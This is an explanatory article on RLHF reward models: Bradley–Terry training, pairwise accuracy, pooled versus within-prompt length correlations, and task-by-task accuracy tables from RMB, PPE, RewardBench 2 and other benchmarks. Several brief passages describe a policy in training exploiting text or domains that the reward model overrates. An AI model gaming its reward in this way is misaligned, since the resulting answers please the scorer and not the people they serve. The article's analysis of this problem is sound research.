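# Length bias in reward models and how their accuracy varies across tasks

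## What do a reward model's accuracy and its length bias measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would judge better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it in place of human graders. No simple program can check whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear, and people cannot read every answer a model produces during training. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

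Researchers have repeatedly found that reward models' scores match human judgment better on some tasks than on others. The scores also tend to rise with the length of the answer, though in some recent models they fall. How serious either flaw appears depends on what the published figures count, and the counting is not straightforward.

### From comparisons to a score

The basic data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), hired labelers saw a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sped this up in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by having labelers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

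*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three datasets whose labels came from different sources. In the first, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In the second, the better answer was the one with more upvotes on the technical forum StackExchange. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, and the one written under instructions such as to be unhelpful was labeled worse. A reward model learns the preferences reflected in its training labels, and its accuracy measures how often it agrees with a particular source of labels.

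To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

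Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where the chosen answer is the one that the judge preferred. If the chosen answer leads by one point the loss is 0.31; if it trails by one point the loss is 1.31.

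This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt doesn't change the loss. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore do not determine whether an answer that scores 4 on one question is better than an answer that scores 3 on another, which affects one of the common measures of length bias.

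### What developers do with the score

Best-of-n selection does not change the language model. The model generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

The other option is to train the language model, which in this role has the name "policy", to produce answers that score well. Left unchecked, such training can push the policy into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

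reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer y, π₀ is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer. It also keeps answers close to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are more reliable.

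Much of this training has used PPO, an algorithm from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that clips its objective so that moving the policy too far in a single update brings no extra gain. DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), fits the policy directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO still includes the KL constraint implicitly, through the starting model.

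The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A constant added to all scores for a prompt cancels out, as it does in the loss, but the size of the differences between scores still matters. With β = 0.04, the value in Singhal and colleagues' standard runs, a bonus of a tenth of a point for being longer would in theory make an answer about twelve times as likely as an otherwise equal one. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a small preference in the scores can still have a large effect.

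### What pairwise accuracy counts

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%. The measure also works for generative reward models, which are language models that write out an assessment and name the better answer. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request, measures how often each type of model picks the right answer.

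A reward model usually can't reach 100% accuracy, because annotators disagree and the label on a test pair is often one person's opinion. Suppose that on every pair 80% of annotators would favour the same answer. A model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a randomly drawn annotator 80% of the time, which is the maximum possible accuracy. Two randomly drawn annotators will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They would also agree 68% of the time if annotators were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the maximum accuracy would then be 68%, so the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the maximum.

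The rate at which annotators agree is the lowest possible ceiling on a reward model's accuracy, and the true ceiling may be well above it. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices reached 72%, so the models' room for improvement was anywhere from almost nothing to eleven points. If a reward model scores 72% on one task and 80% on another, the difference may come more from the annotators than from the model.

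Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores, even though policy training depends on that gap. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than picking the best of several. Zhou and colleagues ran a stricter test in which the model has to rank the best answer above every worse answer in a list. GPT-4o, the strongest model overall in their 2024 comparison, got 81.5% of ordinary pairs and 63.9% of lists right on prompts that tested helpfulness.

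A reward model's accuracy partly predicts how well the trained policy turns out. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and others, who trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the result was 0.75 with best-of-n selection and 0.61 with PPO. But reward models of similar accuracy led to substantially different policies.

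### Measuring length with pairs

The simplest check on length needs no reward model. It predicts that the longer answer in each test pair won and measures how often that is right. On Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, this always-longer rule scored 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1%. These figures describe the labels, so assessing a reward model requires comparing them with its own accuracy. On the first dataset, the one with human judgments, the standard reward model reached 61.5%, about six points above a rule that uses only length.

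Still, a model could beat the rule and lean on length, or barely beat it and not lean on length at all. To tell these apart, researchers split the test pairs into longer-preferred pairs, where the chosen answer is the longer of the two, and shorter-preferred pairs, where it is the shorter. Here is an invented test of 100 pairs:

| | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-preferred | 60 | 48 | 80% |
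| Shorter-preferred | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 64 | 64% |

Always choosing the longer answer gives 60% accuracy, so at 64% the model seems to have learned a little more than length. But when annotators preferred the shorter answer, the model agreed with them in only 16 of 40 pairs, which is worse than chance. It scored the longer answer higher in 72 of the 100 pairs (48 where annotators agreed and 24 where they preferred the shorter one), while annotators preferred the longer answer in 60.

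A reward model's overall accuracy can differ between tasks solely because annotators choose the longer answer more often in one task than in another. For example, a model might be 80% accurate on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and 40% accurate on pairs where they chose the shorter one, whatever the task. Its overall accuracy would be 72% on a task where annotators chose the longer answer 80% of the time, and 52% on a task where they chose it 30% of the time. Readers who don't know how often the longer answer won in each task could easily mistake this 20-point gap for a difference in the model's understanding.

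Some of the gap between the two halves may not be bias, though, because pairs in which the shorter response is preferred may be harder to judge. Stiennon and colleagues ran a comparison that allows for this. They asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the model fell to 62.6% and people fell to 76.4%. The model's twenty-point drop therefore overstates its bias, and the fourteen-point gap between the model and people on those edits is a fairer estimate.

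A bias toward short answers produces the opposite pattern to a bias toward long ones, with high accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer is shorter and low accuracy on pairs where it is longer.

### Measuring length with correlations

The other measures use no labels and show how closely scores follow length. A correlation of +1 means that scores rise linearly with length, −1 means that they fall linearly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The result depends on which answers are included. Pooled correlation combines the answers to many prompts in one calculation. Within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for the answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Singhal and colleagues used eight answers per prompt for this, and Lamparth and colleagues used 64.

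The two can disagree completely. Take two prompts with three answers each, again invented:

| Prompt | Answer length (words) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A factual question | 60 | 3 |
| | 120 | 4 |
| | 180 | 5 |
| A request for advice | 220 | 2 |
| | 280 | 3 |
| | 340 | 4 |

Within each prompt, the score rises by one point for every 60 extra words, so the correlation between length and score is +1 for both prompts, and best-of-three selection returns the longest answer each time. Across all six answers, the correlation is zero because the request for advice draws longer answers and lower scores than the other prompt, which offsets the pattern within each prompt.

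Adding one point to each of the three scores for the request for advice doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, because the score differences within each prompt stay the same. Selection also returns the same answers. But the pooled correlation rises from 0 to 0.52. Pooled correlation therefore partly measures an offset between prompts that the training data does not determine.

The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for how a reward model will behave in use, because best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and policy training likewise depends on differences within a prompt. Lamparth and colleagues also make this point with real models. In five reward models, a published length correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, which on its own would suggest that the correction worked. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation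 rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

Even a reward model's within-prompt correlation with length varies with the prompts and with the language model that wrote the answers. In Lamparth and colleagues' tests, an older reward model, built on the DeBERTa network and released by the OpenAssistant project in 2023, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 on general instructions and 0.30 on school mathematics. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 for the same model, calculated by pooling answers from a broad benchmark and comparing ranks. These figures can all be correct because they measure different things, so a reported "correlation with length" is hard to interpret unless the study specifies which one it measured.

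A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. A reward model that adds 0.01 points per hundred words and one that adds 1 point per hundred words can both have a correlation of 0.7, depending on how much their scores vary for other reasons.

### When a correlation is a bias

Suppose a reward model gets all 100 pairs in the first example right. It still gives the longer answer the higher score in 60 of them, and its scores may well correlate with length. But it has no length bias, because it scores the longer answer higher exactly when the annotators prefer it. Longer answers can contain more of what the reader asked for, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise. Length bias is the part of a model's response to length that goes beyond what length contributes to quality, whether it unduly raises the scores of long answers or short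 ones.

Separating that part out takes an assumption about quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(length of y)

The first term is the score the answer deserves, and the second is a bonus that depends only on length. The method estimates the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length. It assumes that, across the whole dataset, answers of different lengths deserve the same score on average. Where people do want the fuller answer, the method treats that preference as bias and subtracts it.

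Fein and colleagues avoid the assumption by holding correctness fixed. They collected a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) for each of a set of school mathematics problems, then had a language model pad the correct solution to 477 words. A reward model free of length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. Accuracy differed significantly between the two versions in all five reward models they tested, with padding raising it in some and lowering it in others. They state that they are not asking for neutrality toward length in general. A reader may reasonably prefer the short solution to the padded one, but padding alone should not push a correct solution below an incorrect one.

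This test gives stronger evidence than any correlation, but the evidence is narrow. Padding an answer also thins out its content, so the test can't show whether a model is responding to the length or to the thinner content. The test also requires questions with a checkable answer, because a brainstorming request or a rewritten letter has no correct core to hold constant while the length varies.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if an answer's true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and the answer's other features are given. They note that preference data alone do not fully reveal which features are spurious. If better answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a model that rewards quality and a model that rewards length will predict many of the same choices. Telling the two models apart requires pairs in which the better answer is shorter, and some idea of how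 people judge such pairs.

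## How accurate are reward models at brainstorming, question answering, summarisation, rewriting and translation?

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 reward models on the RMB benchmark, which provides the most detailed figures. On each of these five tasks, strong models from 2024 picked the answer labelled as better in 71% to 86% of pairs. Average accuracy across all 19 models ranged from 73% on rewriting to 76% on brainstorming. Individual models vary more between tasks, but they often differ in which tasks they are strong or weak on. GPT-4 provided the labels, so these figures measure agreement with GPT-4 and only indirectly agreement with people.

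### Where the task list comes from

Most of these task categories come from InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues sorted requests to OpenAI's API into ten groups. Generation, such as writing a story, made up 45.6% of requests, open question answering 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4%, rewriting 6.6%, summarisation 4.2% and closed question answering 2.6%. (Closed question answering differs from open in that the prompt supplies the text or options that contain the answer.) Classification, extraction and "other" made up the rest.

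Translation was not a separate group. The survey *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the Chinese dataset BELLE added translation in 2023, along with role-playing, mathematics and code.

Zhou and colleagues kept eight of the ten InstructGPT groups and added code, translation, reasoning and role-playing, for a total of 12 helpfulness tasks. They split these into 37 scenarios because people want different things in different settings, for instance a concise summary but not necessarily a concise story. They divided translation, for example, into general, technical and literary texts, and brainstorming into solving a problem and developing an idea. Another 12 scenarios test whether a reward model prefers harmless answers when a request is dangerous.

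RMB's mix of tasks differs a lot from InstructGPT's. Generation makes up 11% of RMB's helpfulness prompts and code 12%, so a reward model's average on RMB does not estimate its accuracy on the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by task.

### How RMB labels its pairs

The helpfulness half of RMB has 2,134 prompts, mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. All except the translation prompts are in English. Zhou and colleagues dropped any prompt that a weak model, Vicuna-7B, could answer well. This filter may have narrowed the differences between tasks, because tasks with more easy prompts lost more of them.

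They used 14 language models to write answers, 12 of them for the helpfulness half, from Llama-2-7b-chat up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To grade each answer, GPT-4 Turbo first listed up to five features that a very helpful answer to that prompt would have, then scored the answer from 1 to 5 according to how many of them it found. Two answers to the same prompt became a preference pair if their scores differed by less than 2.5 points, excluding ties. This gave 10,067 helpfulness pairs, about five per prompt.

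To check GPT-4's labels, Zhou and colleagues asked students to compare a random sample of pairs. On the helpfulness pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another (75.4% versus 70%). On a separate set of pairs where all three students agreed, GPT-4 matched them 84.7% of the time.

The 75.4% has a margin of error of at least six points because the sample had at most 200 pairs. The students also worked from lists of key features written by GPT-4 and another model, which probably brought their choices closer to GPT-4's. The sample is too small to divide among 12 tasks, so it can't show whether GPT-4's labels are as close to human judgment on rewriting as on code.

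Eurus-RM-7b, a reward model, agreed with GPT-4 on 81.8% of helpfulness pairs. If GPT-4's 75.4% agreement with people holds across the benchmark, the reward model's agreement with people could be anywhere from 57% to 94%, depending on how often it disagrees with GPT-4 on the same pairs as people do. If its disagreements with GPT-4 were unrelated to theirs, the figure would be 66%.

A longer answer has more room to cover all five features used in grading, so GPT-4's scores may favour longer answers more on some tasks than on others. Zhou and colleagues plot the lengths of chosen and rejected answers but don't report how well the always-longer rule does on each task, so it's unclear how much of a gap in accuracy between two tasks comes from length alone.

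### Accuracy by task

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. The first four models are standard reward models, and 7B or 8B in a name means seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are general chatbots used as generative reward models. Zhou and colleagues instructed the generative models to ignore length, an instruction that standard reward models do not take. The last column is the plain average over all 19 models, including several weak ones.

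| Task | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7b | InternLM2-7B-Reward | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 949 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 76.1 |
| Open question answering | 1,542 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 74.7 |
| Closed question answering | 920 | 74.7 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 72.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 73.5 |
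| Summarisation | 530 | 77.5 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 74.7 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 73.8 |
| Rewriting | 458 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 82.2 | 72.8 |
| Translation | 851 | 76.5 | 79.7 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 73.8 |
| Code | 1,224 | 86.9 | 83.7 | 83.5 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 79.5 |
| Reasoning | 1,235 | 80.3 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Generation | 1,109 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 83.5 | 78.4 | 82.5 | 76.5 |
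| Chat | 713 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| Role-playing | 372 | 72.6 | 79.3 | 80.4 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 73.9 |
| Classification | 164 | 73.2 | 84.1 | 81.1 | 75.6 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

Code has the highest average accuracy, and five of the six models are most accurate on it. The sixth, Eurus, does better on classification and brainstorming, but by less than half a point. The averages for the other 11 tasks are within four points of each other.

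Accuracy varies across tasks more for some models than for others. Skywork's spans 16 points, from chat to code, while Eurus's stays within six points and Claude's within about four. The tasks on which a model is most accurate also differ. InternLM2 is more accurate on summarisation than on brainstorming, and the reverse is true for ArmoRM. GPT-4o does nearly as well on translation as on code, while translation is among Eurus's weaker tasks.

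The ranking of the models varies less across tasks than their accuracy does. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model that ranks high on one helpfulness task usually ranks high on the others, though the rankings agree less for code and translation. A developer who needs a reward model for summaries would therefore lose little by picking one that is good overall.

### Which differences exceed the sampling error

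An accuracy p measured on n independent pairs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. At an accuracy of 78%, the margin is 2.1 percentage points for open question answering, 3.8 for rewriting and 6.3 for classification, which has the fewest pairs.

These margins are too small because RMB's pairs are not independent. Each prompt produces several pairs, and the same answer can appear in more than one of them, so a model that misjudges one answer may get several pairs wrong. A more cautious calculation counts each prompt only once, which widens the margins to 8.4 points for rewriting (94 prompts) and 4.3 points for open question answering (357 prompts). The true margin lies between the two calculations. The next table applies both to some of the larger gaps, all in percentage points.

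| Model and comparison | Gap | Margin, counting pairs | Margin, counting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, code over rewriting | 15.5 | 4.5 | 10.1 |
| InternLM2, code over open question answering | 10.7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Skywork, brainstorming over rewriting | 7.8 | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o, translation over rewriting | 7.9 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| InternLM2, summarisation over brainstorming | 5.9 | 4.3 | 9.2 |
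| ArmoRM, brainstorming over summarisation | 5.5 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Eurus, classification over closed question answering | 5.7 | 6.2 | 13.3 |

Only the first two gaps exceed both margins. Most of the gaps that are clearly larger than the sampling error involve code. The difference between Eurus's best and worst tasks could be noise.

Comparing brainstorming, the two kinds of question answering, summarisation, rewriting and translation in pairs gives 90 comparisons across the six models. Only ArmoRM's 8.2-point lead on brainstorming over closed question answering reaches the cautious margin, and it barely does. Chance could easily produce one such result in 90.

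The reversal between InternLM2 and ArmoRM is somewhat more certain than either gap alone. From brainstorming to summarisation, one model gains 5.9 points and the other loses 5.5, a relative change of 11.4 points. The margin of error on that change is about 6 points if the sample size is the number of pairs, and 13 if it is the number of prompts. Both margins are probably too wide, because the two models judged the same pairs and their sampling errors partly cancel. The reversal is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

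RMB also reports accuracy by task for best-of-n, its stricter test on lists of answers, but these columns look unreliable. For all 19 models, the code figure equals the model's overall score. Scores also vary little across the other tasks. Eurus's 12 figures lie between 65.1% and 67.9%, although some tasks have so few lists that chance alone should spread the figures more widely. Classification has 31 lists, and Eurus's score there is 67.2%, which no whole number of correct lists can give (20 would be 64.5% and 21 would be 67.7%). By contrast, 15 of the 19 pairwise figures for classification correspond to whole numbers of pairs. The other four, all from generative models, fall halfway between two whole numbers, as they would if a tie counted as half. Until someone recomputes the best-of-n columns, only the pairwise ones are a sound basis for comparing tasks.

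### The same models with human votes and with tests

Agreement with GPT-4 is a generous measure of a reward model's accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark built from two sources without an AI judge. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers from two language models. The second is a set of problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the researchers sampled 32 answers from a single language model and paired a correct one with an incorrect one.

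LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a post by the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, gives the accuracies on votes about difficult prompts and on programming problems where automatic tests decide which answer is correct. They look quite different from the same models' results on RMB:

| Model | RMB, all helpfulness pairs | Human votes, hard prompts | RMB, code | PPE, code that passes tests |
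|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 | 62.4 | 86.9 | 52 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 78.2 | 62.1 | 83.5 | 44 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7 | 60.6 | 85.9 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 67.3 | 86.3 | 54 |
| Always-longer rule | not reported | 59.8 | not reported | 31 |

On human votes, the three standard reward models are one to three points more accurate than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Their accuracy is lower than on RMB partly because each vote is one user's opinion and the compared answers came from 20 strong models that were often close in quality. Even so, a score near 80% on RMB is weak evidence that a reward model can predict real users' choices much better than length alone.

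The code results change even more. Every reward model scores at or near its best on code in RMB, but close to chance in PPE, where tests decide which programs are correct. RMB's programs came from models of very different strength, and GPT-4 graded them by reading them. PPE's programs came from one model at a time and looked much alike. Always choosing the longer program gets 31% on PPE, so the correct program was usually the shorter one.

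*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, also supports this. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in only 30.7% of the hard code pairs and 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs. Code can therefore be this model's best task or one of its worst, depending on the benchmark. The same could be true of summarisation or rewriting, but these benchmarks have no comparable second set of labels for either task.

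### Do the scores predict how a reward model performs in use?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether RMB scores predict how well reward models do at best-of-n selection. Each standard reward model chose among five answers to prompts from other benchmarks, and the researchers compared the models' ranking by the quality of their choices with their ranking by RMB score. The rank correlations were positive, and generally higher for RMB's lists than for its pairs. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, predicted the results poorly. It sorts its pairs into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, so it has no separate scores for tasks such as summarisation. RMB's leaderboard contains only eight standard reward models, though, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

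A year later, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test for *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to prompts from seven benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Accuracy in a domain tended to track results in related domains. For example, accuracy on mathematics was a good predictor of results on mathematics and programming.

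RewardBench 2 scores were a weaker guide to how well a reward model would train a policy. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7 raised that average to about 60. Three with higher scores, from 69.4 to 72.9, raised it only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Those three were built on a different base model from the policy, which Malik and colleagues identify as the main cause. A benchmark can rule out a bad reward model for PPO, but above a modest score, compatibility with the policy matters more than the score.

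In an LMArena experiment reported by Frick and colleagues, nine reward models each picked the best of 16 answers per prompt for 8,000 prompts. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's picks, and Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the trained models. Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse performance by the trained models. Accuracy on human votes best predicted how well the trained models did.

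The experiment also gives a reason to look at accuracy on individual tasks. LMArena rescaled each reward model's accuracy on several kinds of prompt, such as easy, hard, coding and mathematics, and tested which way of summarising these scores best predicted the votes. Summaries that gave more weight to a model's weakest categories did better than its average, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests this is because a policy in training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. Nine models are too few to confirm the pattern, and the explanation is a conjecture, but if it is right, Skywork's 71% on rewriting matters more than its 78% overall.

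### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have mostly dropped the InstructGPT task list. RewardBench 2 has six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties. In all but ties, a model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Precise instruction following tests constraints such as avoiding the letter u. Focus tests whether an answer to a general request, including writing and question answering, stays on topic. Ties tests whether a model treats equally correct answers alike, and the domain's score combines accuracy with the sizes of the gaps between the scores the model gives to answers.

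| Model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 | 96.2 | 74.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

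The gaps between domains are far wider than on RMB. The 2024 Skywork model's scores span 54 points here and 16 on RMB, so the spread depends heavily on how the designers built each domain. In the focus domain, they produced the wrong answers by having a language model answer an altered version of the question, and a reward model can spot these fairly easily. In the precise instructions domain, all four answers came from the same strong model and differed mainly in whether they met the constraint.

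Some of the pattern from 2024 holds. Each of the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scores lowest on precise instruction following, but the order of the other domains still varies between models. Mathematics is Gemini's best domain but the second worst for Claude Opus 4 and both Skywork models. Between 2024 and 2025, the Skywork model gained 24 points on precise instruction following and about 15 each on factuality and mathematics. It had little room to improve on safety and focus.

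The order of scores across tasks can differ even between reward models trained from the same base model. Malik and colleagues trained such models on two different collections of preference pairs. The model trained on the first collection scored 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on focus, and the model trained on the second scored 62.9% and 93.7%.

Human labels also exist for newer models, though again in different groups. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, released 40,476 human-labeled comparisons in four sets: general requests, science and mathematics, code, and languages other than English. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was about 0.90 for the first three sets and 0.86 for the multilingual one. These values are high partly because the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair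 and discarded pairs where even those differed widely. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, so the lower figure may reflect the annotators as much as the task.

Wang and colleagues no longer test on the original RewardBench because the best models score above 95% on it and some of its pairs contain cues that reveal the correct answer. In its mathematics pairs, for instance, only the correct solution puts its result in a box.

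RMB is still in use, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes it as a test of reward models alongside RewardBench 2. Progress on it has been slow. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model that first selects a few criteria for each case and then rereads the answers with those in mind. It scored 85.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 75.2% for the best 2024 model in their comparison. On RMB it scored 74.7%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-4o in 2024. Both RMB figures are overall scores that combine helpfulness with harmlessness, and pairs of answers with lists, so they don't show which tasks improved. The labels may partly explain the small gain, because they record the judgments of one version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and a better judge of answers need not agree with that version more often.

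## Why is accuracy higher on some tasks than on others?

Four factors could plausibly explain the differences. The test pairs for one task may be easier to tell apart than those for another. Some tasks have right and wrong answers, while others are largely a matter of taste. Annotators may disagree more about some kinds of answer, which makes the labels noisier. A task may also need a skill that a particular reward model lacks, such as reading Chinese. All four factors vary at once in most benchmarks, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that hold some of them fixed.

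### How easy the pairs are to tell apart

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) includes easy and hard pairs for a single task, translation. The pairs come from a dataset in which human translators scored five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. An easy pair consists of the highest-rated and lowest-rated translations, and a hard pair consists of two of the other three, with ratings that are similar but at least half a point apart. Each of four language directions has 100 easy and 100 hard pairs. The table shows the percent accuracy of Eurus-RM-7b and the average for the ten reward models that did best on the whole translation test.

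| Direction | Eurus, easy | Eurus, hard | Ten models, easy | Ten models, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 85 | 59 | 83.7 | 61.8 |
| English to German | 91 | 61 | 91.3 | 62.0 |
| Chinese to English | 92 | 74 | 90.4 | 68.9 |
| English to Chinese | 96 | 82 | 96.5 | 80.5 |

Eurus averages 91% on the easy pairs and 69% on the hard ones, and all ten models score 20 to 24 points lower on the hard ones. On RMB, Eurus's best and worst tasks were only six points apart. Eurus would score 85.5% on a benchmark with three easy translation pairs for every hard one, and 74.5% on one with the opposite mix. Two tasks could easily differ that much in their mix of pairs by accident.

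On the hard pairs, all ten models are also more accurate from English to Chinese than from German to English, by 19 points on average. The models may be better at judging Chinese translations, or the Chinese translations in each pair may have differed more in quality. Gureja and colleagues chose the hard pairs partly by rank, so the typical gap in ratings can vary between directions, and they don't report that gap.

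RMB also doesn't give the typical difference in score for each task, so a task whose answers vary more in quality would look like one that reward models are good at.

### Tasks without a right answer

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove objective errors from the comparison. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of answers in eight genres, from poetry to product manuals. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request, and an automatic filter discarded answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the request. Trained annotators scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

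| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | standard | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | standard | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | standard | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | standard | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

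The standard reward models average 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got 80% of the writing pairs in RMB right, but 52% to 53% here. The drop is large, but the labels also changed, from GPT-4's judgments using a checklist to people's judgments of creativity.

The three generative reward models that Ying and colleagues tested, which reason before they judge, average 64.6% over both languages. The paper contrasts the 52.7% with 81.8%, which is the best generative model's score in English. Another generative model of the same size scored 25 points lower in English. Fourteen general chatbots, several of which also reason before answering, average 53.9%. Reasoning alone evidently isn't enough to judge creative writing well, and it is unclear what the best model does differently.

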